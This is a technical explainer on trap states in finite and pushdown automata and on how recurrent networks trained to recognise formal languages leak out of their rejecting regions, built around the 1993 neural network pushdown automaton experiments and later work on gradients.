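# Trap-state monitors for learned automata: why a rejecting state may not stay closed, and how illegal strings get through

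## What is a trap state, and what would it mean for a neural network to have one?

A trap state is a rejecting state that a string-reading machine cannot leave, whatever input follows. The concept comes from automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then classify it as legal or illegal. Any system that does this is a recogniser, and the set of strings it should classify as legal is its language. In many languages, a single wrong symbol can make a string illegal regardless of what comes after it, so an exact machine moves into its trap state and stays there until the input ends.

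Researchers have also trained neural networks to do the work of such machines, using example strings labelled legal or illegal. These networks have no trap state built in. At best, a network learns a rejecting region, a set of internal states that serves as the trap, but training doesn't guarantee that the network will stay in that region once it enters. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) reported escapes from the trap in a trained network and recommended a monitor that permanently rejects a string the first time the network enters the trap.

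### A three-state automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. A fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and the input symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. As Straubing and Weil (2010) explain in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, the current state holds all the information the automaton can use about its past input.

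Take the language of all strings over the symbols a and b that never contain "bb". To decide membership it is enough to know whether a "bb" has already occurred and, if not, whether the last symbol was a b. That makes three states:

| State | What the string so far looks like | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | no "bb", and the last symbol is not b | 0 | 1 | yes |
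| 1 | no "bb", and the last symbol is b | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | "bb" has occurred | 2 | 2 | no |

On the string "abba", the automaton starts in state 0, stays there on the first a, moves to state 1 on the first b and to state 2 on the second, and stays in state 2 on the final a. State 2 is not accepting, so the string is illegal. State 2 is a trap because it rejects and both symbols lead from it back to itself, as the last row of the table shows.

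A trap state is also called a dead state, a "rejecting sink" (in *Decomposing Finite Languages* (2023)) or a "sink reject state" (in Yellin and Weiss's *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021)). Diagrams often leave out the state and the arrows that would lead to it. Straubing and Weil describe a coffee machine that takes coins until their sum reaches 25 cents. Its accepting state has no outgoing arrows, so the diagram doesn't show what happens if another coin is inserted. They complete the automaton by adding a trap state z, sending every missing arrow to it, and making every symbol loop from z back to z. The completed machine accepts the same strings as before.

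An automaton can have more than one trap state. For example, splitting state 2 into two copies that transition to each other on every symbol would not change the language. Yellin and Weiss therefore define sink reject states as the largest set of non-accepting states from which every defined transition leads back into the set, so a run that enters the set cannot leave it.

A minimal automaton, one with no redundant states, has at most one trap state. *Minimization of Automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) defines the future of a state as the set of strings that lead from it to acceptance, and calls an automaton minimal if no two of its states have the same future. Every trap state has an empty future, so a minimal automaton cannot have two. The three-state "no bb" automaton is minimal because its states have different futures: the whole language for state 0, the strings in the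 language that do not begin with b for state 1, and the empty set for state 2. Berstel and colleagues add that the minimal automaton for a language is unique, so the language alone determines whether it has a trap state.

### Illegal for good and illegal so far

A rejecting state need not be a trap. Suppose the rule also required each string to end in a. Then "ab" would be illegal, but adding an a would make it legal, whereas nothing added to "abb" could make it legal. Someone who saw only whether each string was accepted or rejected could not tell the two cases apart.

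Runtime verification checks the events in a running system against a rule as they arrive. In *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) call a rule currently violated if the sequence so far breaks it but some continuation would satisfy it, and permanently violated if no continuation would. Satisfaction divides in the same way. In a finite automaton, a non-accepting state means permanent violation if no accepting state is reachable from it, and current violation otherwise. Straubing and Weil's procedure for finding useful states checks this by working backwards from the accepting states. Each round adds the states that lead into those already found, and the procedure finishes in at most as many rounds as there are states. Any state it never finds is a trap. Only the permanent verdicts are final, and *Monitoring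 Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) points out that the analysis can stop once one of them arrives.

A string causes a permanent violation when no continuation can make it legal, and such a string is called a bad prefix. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) gives the standard definition for infinite strings, which also works for finite strings if the empty continuation counts. (The same paper uses "trap" for a certain set of bad prefixes, not for a trap state.) In the "no bb" language, "abb" is a bad prefix, and so is every string that begins with "abb". A string is a bad prefix exactly when it leads the language's minimal complete automaton to a state with an empty future, so a language has bad prefixes if and only if that automaton has a trap state.

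Some languages have no trap state. One example is the set of strings over a and b with an even number of b's. Its automaton needs only two states, one for an even count and one for an odd count, and each b switches between them. A string with an odd count, such as "ab", is illegal, but adding one more b makes it legal. Every illegal string can be corrected this way, so the automaton needs no trap state. A network that learned this language could still make many errors, but leaving a trap state would not be one of them.

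The three languages sort out as follows.

| Language | Illegal strings that a continuation can repair | Bad prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| never "bb" | none | every string containing "bb" |
| never "bb", and ends in a | for example "ab" | every string containing "bb" |
| even number of b's | all illegal strings | none |

The "no bb" language is the clearest of these for studying traps, because every rejection in it is permanent. A network that rejects a string and later accepts a continuation of it must therefore have made a mistake.

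A finite automaton's diagram shows whether a violation is permanent because the automaton stores nothing except its current state. Winkler and colleagues give an example where this method fails. A rule requires each number in a sequence to exceed the one before it, and requires the number 2 to appear somewhere. After 0 and 1, the rule is currently violated, since 2 may still come. After 0 and 3, it is permanently violated, because every later number must exceed 3. But if an automaton records only which conditions held at each step, its diagram still shows a path from the current state to acceptance, because the state does not include the number 3.

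### Pushdown automata

A pushdown automaton also keeps information outside its states, but in a form that is easier to handle. It is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory of unlimited depth in which it can add a symbol on top (a push) or remove the top one (a pop). Its next move depends on the state, the input symbol and the top of the stack. The stack lets it recognise languages that no finite automaton can. One of these is the language on which Sun and colleagues found their escapes, which consists of strings such as "abcba", where a marker c separates a sequence of a's and b's from its mirror image. A finite automaton would need a different state for every possible first half. The pushdown automaton pushes each symbol before the c, pops one for each matching symbol after it, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end. At the first mismatch it enters a trap state. For example, no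 continuation of "abca" can be accepted, because the first symbol after the c had to be b, whereas "abcb" only needs a final a.

### A network as a set of maps

A recurrent neural network reads a string in the same step-by-step fashion, but its internal state s is a list of numbers and not one item from a finite set. In the basic form that Sun and colleagues describe, the new value of unit i is

s′_i = g(Σ W_ijk s_j I_k + θ_i),

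where the sum runs over j and k, the s_j are the old values of the units, the I_k encode the input symbol, and training sets the weights W and the biases θ. The function g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. If each symbol has an input unit of its own, which is 1 when that symbol arrives and 0 otherwise, then on the symbol a every term belonging to another symbol drops out. What remains depends on the old state alone. Write it as s′ = F_a(s). The network is then a set of maps, one for each symbol, together with a start state and a threshold: if one chosen unit stands above 0.5 when the string ends, the answer is "legal".

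Unlike the coffee machine, such a network has no missing arrows. Each map assigns a next state to every state, including those that should only occur after a fatal error. Something in the space of states therefore has to do the work of z. A single point that maps exactly to itself would do, but that is more than the job requires, and Yellin and Weiss's set of sink reject states suggests the looser condition. A set R of network states is a closed rejecting region if

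1. F_a(R) lies inside R for every symbol a of the alphabet, and
2. R contains no accepting state.

Once the network's state is in R, the first condition keeps it there after each further symbol, and so through a continuation of any length. The second condition means that the network rejects at each of those steps. A condition on single steps therefore covers infinitely many strings. The empty set meets both conditions, so a useful region must also be one that the network enters on bad prefixes. If the network has a stack, its next state also depends on the stack reading, and the first condition must hold for every reading that can occur.

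One unit is enough to show this for the "no bb" language. Let the state be a single number s that starts at 1, and let

F_a(s) = g(40s − 10) and F_b(s) = g(10.4s − 10).

On "abba" the state goes from 1 to 1.00, 0.60, 0.02 and 0.0001, so the answers after each symbol are legal, legal, illegal, illegal. Let R be the interval from 0 to 0.2. Both maps increase with s, so to check that the state can't leave R we only need to test the upper end, where F_a gives about 0.12 and F_b about 0.0004. Both values are inside R, and all of R is below the threshold. Two b's in a row bring any state to 0.03 or less, and legal strings never bring it below 0.59, so the network recognises the language exactly at every length.

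Now change three of the numbers:

F_a(s) = g(40s − 4) and F_b(s) = g(4.4s − 4).

The second network still accepts every legal string, and it classifies all strings of up to two symbols correctly. Since every rejection in this language should be permanent, its intended rejecting region is everything at or below 0.5. After "bb" it goes wrong:

| String read | State | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
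| b | 0.60 | legal | yes |
| bb | 0.20 | illegal | yes |
| bba | 0.98 | legal | no |
| bbab | 0.58 | legal | no |
| bbabb | 0.19 | illegal | yes |

The third symbol produces a leak, a transition that takes the network out of its rejecting region after a bad prefix. The leak causes the network to falsely accept "bba" and "bbab", which means it classifies these illegal strings as legal. The same leak occurs on "bbabb", but the network gives the right answer because the second "bb" pushes the state down again, so testing only the final answer would miss the leak. A false acceptance can also occur without a leak, if the network never enters the rejecting region.

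A leak can also take several steps. After "bbb", the second network's state is 0.04, and three more a's move it to 0.09, then 0.42, then practically 1. Five a's in a row lift the state above the threshold even from 0, its lowest possible value, so this network has no nonempty closed rejecting region, however small.

A region that fails the first condition has an exit somewhere, but there may be no bad prefix that leads to it. In the first network, for example, the wider region from 0 to 0.5 is not closed either, since F_a sends 0.4 to 0.998. But no string brings that network to 0.4, and it never leaks.

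## What did the 1993 experiment find?

Sun and colleagues found leaks in a network that had help learning its trap state. They trained it with a dead-state hint, extra supervision that marks the symbol at which a string becomes irreparably illegal. The network learned to enter the trap at that symbol, but it did not reliably stay there.

### The dead-state hint

The hint comes from *Using Prior Knowledge in a NNPDA to Learn Context-Free Languages*, a paper by Das, Giles and Sun for the 1992 NIPS conference. It concerns the same kind of network, the neural network pushdown automaton (NNPDA). Das and colleagues point out that part of an illegal string can be useless for training. In the language aⁿbⁿ, for example, a run of a's precedes an equally long run of b's. If a string begins "aaaaba", the last of these a's makes it illegal however it continues, so the symbols after it carry no further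 information about the language. They therefore assume a teacher who knows the grammar and can point to the first such symbol. The network stops reading the string there, and training adjusts the weights so that one designated unit, the dead-state neuron, becomes active.

Without the hint, the network gets no correction until the string ends. A legal string should end with the output neuron's value, S, at 1 and the stack length, L, at 0, so its error is ½[(1 − S)² + L²]. An illegal string should miss at least one of these targets, so its error is S − L when that difference is positive and zero otherwise. With the hint, the error for an illegal string that has reached its fatal symbol is ½(1 − S_dead)², where S_dead is the value of the dead-state neuron. This error omits the stack length because no continuation could make the string legal. Illegal strings that could still become legal, such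 as "aab", keep the ordinary error.

Das and colleagues trained networks with and without the hint on four languages. An epoch is one pass through the training set. The last two columns give the share of test strings the network classified correctly.

| Language | Epochs with hint | Epochs without | Correct with hint | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced parentheses | 50–80 | 50–80 | 100% | 100% |
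| aⁿbⁿ | 150–250 | 150–250 | 100% | 98.97% |
| aⁿbⁿcbᵐaᵐ | 150 | no convergence | 96.02% | none |
| aⁿ⁺ᵐbⁿcᵐ | 150–250 | no convergence | 100% | none |

The hint made almost no difference on the two easy languages, but training on the other two succeeded only with it. These figures come from third-order networks, in which each weight multiplies a state value, an input value and a stack value together. *Learning Context-free Grammars* (1992), by the same three researchers, had already introduced the dead state and also tested simpler networks, where the hint mattered more. A first-order network, whose weights act on one value at a time, never learned balanced parentheses without the hint but made no errors with it.

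The scores are less informative about the trap itself. Das and colleagues tested on all strings up to length 15, but neither paper states whether the network kept reading after a fatal symbol during the tests. If it stopped there, a perfect score shows only that the dead-state neuron came on in time. Das and colleagues also report 65,534 test strings, which is the count for a two-symbol alphabet, so it is unclear how they tested the two languages that contain a c.

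### A controller with a continuous stack

The 1993 network has two parts, a recurrent controller and an external stack. The stack is continuous, so each symbol on it has a length between 0 and 1. At every step the controller produces an action A between −1 and 1. If A is positive, the controller pushes the current input symbol onto the stack with length A. If A is negative, it removes a total length of |A| from the top, which can span several symbols. The controller reads the stack down to a depth of 1, so a single reading might consist of 0.4 of an a and 0.6 of a b.

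The stack is continuous so that the weights can be trained by gradient descent, which changes them by small amounts according to how the error responds. With an ordinary stack, a tiny weight change can replace the symbol on top with a different one and make the error jump. A continuous stack avoids this because its reading changes only slightly.

For the palindrome language, WcW′ in the notation of Sun and colleagues, the controller has four state neurons. Their values change by the rule for the basic recurrent network, with the stack reading R as an extra factor:

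s′_i = g(Σ W_ijkl s_j R_k I_l + θ_i),

where the sum runs over j, k and l.

Choosing the stack action required more than a third-order rule. Suppose the input and the top of the stack are both a. The right action is a push before the marker c and a pop after it. The controller has to use its state alone to distinguish the two cases, and the states that arise during training are not separated well enough for a third-order rule to do this. Sun and colleagues found that second- and third-order networks could not learn the language even with hints. Das and colleagues had managed it for two symbols, but only by training on bracketed strings, which in effect revealed the stack actions.

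The remedy was a "full-order" rule for the action, which Sun (1993), in *Learning context-free grammar with enhanced neural network pushdown automaton*, had presented at a colloquium that April. It treats each state neuron's value as the probability that the neuron is 1. The four neurons then define a probability P_J for each of the 16 possible patterns of zeros and ones, and the action is

A = Σ W_Jkl P_J R_k I_l.

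Each weight in this sum lies between −1 and 1 and represents the appropriate action for one combination of pattern, stack symbol and input symbol. The network's action is an average of these actions, weighted by how closely each combination matches the current one.

The network accepts a string if, at the end of the string, the last state neuron is above 0.5 and the total stack length is at most 0.5. It rejects the string if either condition fails. The last state neuron also signals the trap.

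### Training on palindromes

Where Das and colleagues had used a separate dead-state neuron with a target of 1, Sun and colleagues gave the last state neuron a target of 0 for the trap and 1 everywhere else. Training thus had three kinds of target:

| String | Example | Target for the last neuron | Target for the stack length |
|---|---|---|---|
| legal | abcba | 1 | 0 |
| illegal but repairable | abcb | 1 | at least 1 |
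| bad prefix | abca | 0 at the fatal symbol | none |

Nobody tells the network the exact stack length for a repairable string. Training pulls the length towards 1 if it is below 0.9 and otherwise increases it slightly. For a bad prefix, training stops at the fatal symbol, so the network never practises a step that starts in the trap, a likely cause of leaks. (For the simpler language 1ⁿ0ⁿ, Sun and colleagues worked without the hint and retrained the network on its own errors.)

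The first training set contained all 39 strings of up to three symbols, and the second all 363 strings of up to five. Few of these strings are legal, so Sun and colleagues added the four legal strings of length five to the first set and the eight of length seven to the second. They also presented one legal string for every five illegal ones and used a learning rate five times as high for the legal strings. The network trained for 200 epochs on each set, and its average error fell to about 0.06.

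Of the 363 strings in the second set, 252 are bad prefixes. The network therefore had many examples of fatal errors, although it never received the last symbol of most of these strings. One such string, "acabc", is the clearest case of a leak.

### The first test: no rounding and no monitor

Sun and colleagues first tested the network as training had left it, with continuous values for its neurons and its stack. They switched the trap-state monitor off, so that the network read every string to its end whatever the last neuron did on the way. The test covered all 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols, and the network made four errors:

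| String | Correct answer | Last neuron | Stack length | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ababcbaba | legal | 0.9898 | 1.0776 | illegal |
| abbacabba | legal | 0.9973 | 0.7301 | illegal |
| bbbacabbb | legal | 0.9994 | 0.5302 | illegal |
| abcbbbcbb | illegal | 0.9744 | 0.4543 | legal |

An error rate of four in 29,523 makes the network look better than it was. Only 31 of the strings are legal, so a recogniser that rejected everything would have made 31 errors. The training sets had contained all 15 legal strings of up to seven symbols. The only legal strings new to the network were the 16 of length nine, and it rejected three of them.

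These three false rejections happen because the stack is too long, not because of the trap. The last neuron is close to 1 in each case, as it should be. Sun and colleagues trace the problem through "ababcbaba". After the c, the network should pop one whole symbol at each of four steps. It pops 0.9981, then 0.8207, then 0.8674. By the last step, the leftovers have shifted the stack so far that the reading is 0.6467 of an a and 0.3533 of a b. The input a no longer matches cleanly, so the network pops only 0.2757, and a stack length of 1.0776 remains. These small errors accumulate as strings get longer. Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) designed a neural stack and proved that it stays close to a discrete stack after any number of operations.

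The false acceptance, "abcbbbcbb", is more relevant here. The string has "ab" before the first c, so the next two symbols must be b and then a. The fifth symbol is b instead of a, and no later symbols can make the string legal. The network still accepts it four symbols later, with the last neuron at 0.9744 and the stack length just below the threshold.

Sun and colleagues print no step-by-step trace for this string, but the test results allow a partial reconstruction. All the beginnings of "abcbbbcbb" have fewer than nine symbols, so they were test strings too, and none of them is among the four errors. The network must therefore have rejected "abcbb", "abcbbb", "abcbbbc" and "abcbbbcb", each of them correctly, and then reversed itself on the final b. In the "no bb" language of the previous section, that would be enough to prove a leak. Here it isn't, because the network can also reject on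 stack length. There are two possibilities:

1. The last neuron fell below 0.5 at some point after the fatal b and later rose again. This would be a leak.
2. The last neuron stayed above 0.5 throughout, and the stack alone caused the four rejections. The network would then never have entered its trap.

The second possibility is plausible because training left some error, even though "abcbb" was a training string with a target of 0 for the last neuron. A monitor would have caught the mistake in the first case and missed it in the second.

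### "acabc", symbol by symbol

For another string, "acabc", Sun and colleagues do print the full trace. The first three symbols form the legal string "aca". Any symbol after that is fatal, so an exact recogniser enters its trap on the b and ignores the final c. The trained network did this:

| Symbol read | Last neuron | Stack action | Stack length | Answer at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9580 | push 1.0000 | 1.0000 | illegal |
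| c | 0.9599 | push 0.1323 | 1.1323 | illegal |
| a | 0.9995 | pop 0.9869 | 0.1454 | legal |
| b | 0.0003 | push 0.7667 | 0.9121 | illegal |
| c | 0.9684 | push 0.9684 | 1.8805 | illegal |

Up to the fourth symbol, the network works as intended. It stores the a, pushes only a little of the c, and pops the a when its mirror image arrives. At the b, the last neuron drops to 0.0003, which clearly marks entry into the trap. At the next c, the neuron leaks out of the trap, rising back to 0.9684.

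The network rejects "acabc" only because the stack is too long. The network happened to push on both of the last two symbols, which left a stack length of 1.8805, and acceptance requires 0.5 or less. If the final answer had depended on the last neuron alone, the network would have wrongly accepted the string.

(The last neuron and the stack action have the same four digits in the final row. The stack total confirms the action, so a copying slip in the neuron's value is possible. In the text, however, Sun and colleagues explicitly describe the final state as a non-trap state.)

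In 1993 Sun and colleagues used the word "Fortunately" in describing the two pushes. A later version, a book chapter based on lectures given in 1997, replaced the word with a remark that the pushes were due to training. The training procedure gives little direct support for that explanation, at least for the second push. Training on "acabc" ended at the b, set no target for the stack there, and never processed the c that followed. The network's response to that c therefore carried over from other situations.

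The trap holds for the other illegal string with a printed trace, "bacba", whose fourth symbol should have been an a. When the network reads the b, its last neuron falls to 0.0260, and it stays low, at 0.0054, after the final a. The stack length reaches 3.6539, so the string fails both conditions for acceptance.

The two traces are useful to compare because their trap states are so similar. Just after the fatal b, the four state neurons are at (0.2055, 0.9749, 0.6775, 0.0003) in "acab" and (0.2890, 0.9472, 0.9021, 0.0260) in "bacb". Both round to (0, 1, 1, 0), and most of the stack reading in each is a b. From there, an a keeps the network in the trap but a c releases it, so a single symbol seems to be enough to stop the region from being closed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the exact states and stack readings differ.

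After the final c of "acabc", the state rounds to (0, 1, 0, 1), the same pattern that appears just after the c in the legal string "ababcbaba". In both strings, the c comes directly after a b. The controller therefore reacts to the second, illegal c in "acabc" much as it reacts to a proper marker in the middle of a palindrome, and its rounded state no longer shows that an error has occurred.

### The second test: rounding and the monitor together

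Sun and colleagues then quantised the network by rounding each state neuron to 0 or 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and each stack-action weight to −1, 0 or 1. The rounded network has only 16 possible states, and it pushes and pops whole symbols. At the same time, they switched on the trap-state monitor. As soon as the last neuron became 0, they stopped reading the string and classified it as illegal. A string that was read to its end counted as legal if the stack was then empty.

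Any such monitor must not check the last neuron until after the first symbol. The network's start state is (1, 0, 0, 0), so that neuron is already 0 before the first symbol, and a monitor that checked it then would reject every string.

In this form the network classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to fifteen symbols correctly. It is tempting to compare this with the four errors of the first test and to credit the monitor, but two things changed between the tests. Two of the four possible combinations have no reported error count:

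| | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | 4 errors in 29,523 strings | not reported |
| Rounded values | not reported | 0 errors in 21,523,359 strings |

Some of the credit can still be assigned by reasoning. A trap-state monitor can turn an acceptance into a rejection, but it can never do the reverse. It could not have repaired the three false rejections, so that improvement must come from the rounding, which removes the leftovers on the stack. Experience with balanced parentheses points the same way. There Sun and colleagues used no trap-state monitor, and rounding the state neurons to five levels corrected every error the network had made on random strings of 50 to 100 symbols. (Popping an empty stack did count as a violation in that experiment.)

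That leaves one error, the false acceptance of "abcbbbcbb", which either the monitor or the rounding could have removed. If the continuous network had entered its trap at the b that made the string illegal, the monitor alone would have been enough. If not, the rounding was needed, either to move the network into the trap at that b or to correct the stack. Testing the continuous network with the monitor and the rounded network without it would separate the two effects.

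The second test is also smaller than its 21.5 million strings suggest. Of those strings, 99.4 per cent are bad prefixes, and in the automaton that Sun and colleagues extracted from the rounded network, every mismatch leads directly to the trap. The monitored network therefore stops at the first fatal symbol and never reads the rest of the string. All strings that are identical up to and including that symbol produce the same run, so there are only about 195,000 distinct runs. These are still enough to test thoroughly whether the network enters the trap when it should and stays out when it should not. They cannot be used to check for leaks out of the trap, because the monitor ends each run as soon as the network enters it.

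### The two leaking strings

A perfect score on a finite set of strings does not prove that a network has learned the language, as Sun and colleagues themselves point out. They therefore went on to extraction, the derivation of an explicit automaton from the trained network. Starting from the initial state, they tried every possible input on the rounded network and recorded each transition, ending a path whenever it arrived in the trap. This produced twelve states. The book chapter by Sun and colleagues lists their codes, and five of them are trap states:

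- (0, 1, 1, 0)
- (0, 0, 1, 0)
- (0, 1, 0, 0)
- (1, 1, 0, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 0)

They then merged equivalent states. They treated all five trap states as equivalent and merged one other pair, which left an automaton with seven states. In the final diagram, the one remaining trap state leads back to itself on every input.

Sun and colleagues say they assumed that arrow, rather than extracting it from the network, because they knew in advance how a trap state should behave. Their extraction cut off every path at the trap, so it contained no information about what came next. Merging the five rejecting states relies on the same assumption, because they are interchangeable only if none of them can lead back to an accepting state.

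When they did examine the transitions out of the trap states, they found leaks, and they give two strings as examples:

| String | First fatal symbol | Symbols after it | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| bbcbabacabab | the 5th, an a | 7 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| aaacabbcb | the 6th, a b | 3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) |

In both final states the last neuron is 1, so the network ends outside the trap even though the string became illegal several symbols earlier. Rounding gave the trap states clean codes, but some transitions out of them still lead to the wrong state, the same problem that appeared in the continuous network's trace of "acabc".

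The final states also occur after beginnings that can still be completed into legal strings. The network's state rounds to (1, 0, 1, 1) after an initial b and to (1, 1, 1, 1) after "ab". As with "acabc", once the network has leaked, its controller is in a state that also occurs on good strings, so only the stack can still distinguish the two cases.

The two strings are evidence of leaks but not of false acceptances. Sun and colleagues report that both strings end in non-trap states, but acceptance also requires an empty stack, and they report neither acceptance nor stack lengths. We know that the continuous network rejected "aaacabbcb", because the string was part of the first test and is not among the four errors. Nobody knows how the rounded network would have classified either string without the monitor. The only false acceptance recorded in this experiment is "abcbbbcbb", in the continuous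 network, and nobody has shown that a leak caused it.

Sun and colleagues also don't say how many transitions led out of the trap, or what share of illegal strings would have reached one. The first figure would have been easy to supply, because they say they checked all the possible transitions, and five trap states, three input symbols and four possible stack readings (a, b, c or empty) give only 60 combinations. They also describe only one trained network for this language, and call their training results "illustrative not exhaustive or complete". A network with different starting weights might have leaked more, less or not at all.

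The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the extracted automaton correctly recognises unseen strings of arbitrary length. For palindromes, this can be true only of the diagram with the assumed arrow. The rounded network running by itself differs from that diagram because some of its trap states have exits. It will behave like the diagram only if something outside the network supplies the missing arrow.

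Because of these leaks, Sun and colleagues recommended using the monitor in recognition as well as in training. The monitor rejects a string as soon as it recognises that the network has entered a trap state. It rejects "bbcbabacabab" at the fifth symbol, so the network never reads the remaining seven, which would have carried it out of the trap. It rejects "aaacabbcb" at the sixth. The monitor does not change the weights, so every leak is still present in the network, but no string can reach one through a trap state that the monitor has recognised.

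## Why does training leave the rejecting region open?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights only in response to errors on the training strings. It can therefore close an exit from the rejecting region only if some training string takes the network through that exit and produces an error large enough to change the weights noticeably. Common training methods make both unlikely.

### Steps that training never takes

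Sun and colleagues stopped reading each bad prefix at the first symbol that ruled out any legal continuation, so their network was never trained on a step that starts in the trap state. Two networks that differ only in their transitions from the trap state would therefore have exactly the same training error.

Where training has supplied no examples, the network's next state is a by-product of weights trained on other examples. Sun and colleagues point out that if every state had its own neuron, each weight would belong to a single transition. Their controller instead represents states as patterns over four shared neurons. A weight that links the second neuron, the stack symbol b and the input c therefore affects the next state from every pattern in which the second neuron is on, including any trap state.

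This could explain why the final c of "acabc" takes the network out of its trap state, much like the marker in the legal string "ababcbaba" would. Just before that c and just before the marker, the second and third neurons are on and the top of the stack is mostly a b, so these two neurons push the last neuron in the same direction both times. Sun and colleagues don't publish the weights, so nobody can check how much these two neurons contribute to the escape.

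The claim that stopping early caused the leaks is an inference. The 1993 report does not compare its network with one trained past the trap, which might have leaked too. An untrained transition also does not have to leak. Training had not covered the last symbol of "bacba" either, but the trap held on that step.

### One label at the end of the string

The obvious alternative is to read every illegal string to its end and train on the final answer. The steps inside the rejecting region then contribute to the error, but the label doesn't show where the string became illegal. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) explain that this is difficult because each example supplies a single bit of information and the gradient starts only at the last step. Sun and colleagues compared their own training without the hint to reinforcement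 learning, because that training assigned no credit or blame before the end of the input.

In the "no bb" language, a network can correctly reject "bbab" by entering its trap state at the second b and staying there. It can also do so by ignoring the "bb" and rejecting any string that ends in "bab", which is the wrong rule. Only other strings, such as the legal "abab", can show that a network isn't using the wrong rule.

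Researchers often add a task that gives feedback at every step. In next-symbol prediction, the network must predict after each symbol which symbols could come next in a legal string and whether the string could end there. After a bad prefix, the correct answer is that no symbol can follow and the string can't end, which exactly describes a trap state. However, Butoi and colleagues apply this task only to legal strings, which never contain a bad prefix. The network therefore learns which symbols can't come next, but it isn't trained on what to predict after one of them appears.

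The end label is an even weaker training signal when the symbol that makes a string illegal comes long before the end. To reject the string permanently, the network must hold one bit until the string ends. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, call this information latching. They tested it on a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself. The first three inputs determined the correct answer, the rest were noise, and the error was measured only at the end. A solution exists, because with a feedback weight above 1 the neuron has two stable values and small noise can't move it from one to the other. Training could also adjust the first three inputs to suit the neuron. Even so, with sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and longer sequences made success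 harder.

The reason lies in how the gradient travels back through the string. If C is the error after the last step T, its gradient with respect to the weights W is

∂C/∂W = Σ_τ (∂C/∂s_T)(∂s_T/∂s_τ)(∂s_τ/∂W),

where the sum runs over all steps τ, and the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights at step τ. The middle factor measures how much a small change in the state at step τ would alter the final state. It is a product of one-step derivatives. Bengio and colleagues prove that it shrinks towards zero as the distance grows whenever the network holds its bit securely against noise. The result also covers networks that jump from one stable state to another, as a network imitating a finite automaton would.

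Bengio and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a system in which one part detects an event and the other stores it. For the rule "no bb", the detector has to recognize the second b and the memory has to store the rejection. Until the memory works, the detector has little influence on the final answer, so the label at the end of the string can hardly train it. Even after that, the gradient shrinks on its way back to the detector.

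The one-unit networks from the first section show how large this effect can be. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are original arithmetic, not published results.) In the network with a closed rejecting region, if ten a's follow "bb", a small change in the state after "bb" shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁷ by the time it reaches the final state. This shrinkage does no harm, because the network's answer is already right.

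The leaky network can also receive almost no correction when it makes a mistake. It wrongly accepts both "bba" and "bbaa". For "bba", the factor between the state after "bb" and the final state is 0.62, so the correction gets through. For "bbaa", the extra a cuts the factor to about 10⁻¹⁴. After the leak, the network settles on the accepting side, where its state is as stable as a sound network's would be on the rejecting side. With a squared error, like those used in 1993, almost no correction then reaches the step that leaked. Cross-entropy, the error function that Butoi and colleagues use, offsets the shrinkage at the last step only, so the correction fades one symbol later.

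Bengio and colleagues stress that training is still possible despite these difficulties. They found that a network trained first on short sequences quickly settled into a good solution, which is consistent with the difference between "bba" and "bbaa". *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) later proposed a partial remedy, a soft constraint that counteracts vanishing gradients.

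In one of the 1993 experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a network mostly on whole strings for the language 1ⁿ0ⁿ. They used no dead-state hint and stopped a string early only if the network tried to pop more than the stack held. After 100 epochs on 27 strings, the network made six errors on strings of up to eight symbols. All the errors they list are illegal strings that it accepted. One is "10101000", where the third symbol is fatal and five more follow. After five rounds of adding the errors to the training set and retraining, the network classified all 2,097,150 strings of up to twenty symbols correctly. They print no traces of the early errors, so these may have been leaks or failures to detect the violation. Either way, the end labels on the original 27 strings weren't enough until they added strings the network had misclassified.

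### Why random strings hide leaks

A random illegal string usually breaks the rule more than once. Under the rule "no bb", each pair of neighbouring symbols has a one in four chance of being "bb", so a random string of length 20 contains 4.75 violations on average. If a network leaks out of its rejecting region after the first violation, there is usually another later in the string that can send it back before the string ends, as happened with "bbabb" in the first section. The network then correctly rejects the string, so the leak produces no error to train on.

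A string with exactly one "bb" gives the network only one violation to detect, and such strings can be counted. A run of three b's counts as two violations, so the part before the "bb" must be legal and not end in b, and the part after it must be legal and not begin with b. There are F_(m+1) ways to fill a part of length m, where F₁ = F₂ = 1 and each later Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. Multiplying the two counts for each position of the "bb" and adding the products gives the following totals, which are also this report's own calculations.

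| String length | Illegal strings | Exactly one "bb" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 235 | 27% |
| 20 | 1,030,865 | 59,155 | 5.7% |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.8 billion | 0.16% |

Even these strings don't all expose a leak, because the violation may come too late in the string for the network to leave the rejecting region afterwards. Only 4,181 of the illegal strings of length 20, or 0.4 per cent, begin with "bb" and never repeat it, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four.

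How well a leaky network scores therefore depends on how quickly it leaks. Imagine a recogniser that notices every "bb" but forgets it after reading d more symbols without another one. It wrongly accepts an illegal string exactly when at least d symbols follow the last "bb". For long random strings the share of such errors is close to F_(d+3)/2^(d+1). At length 100 this gives:

| Symbols until it forgets | Random illegal strings wrongly accepted |
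|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.16% |

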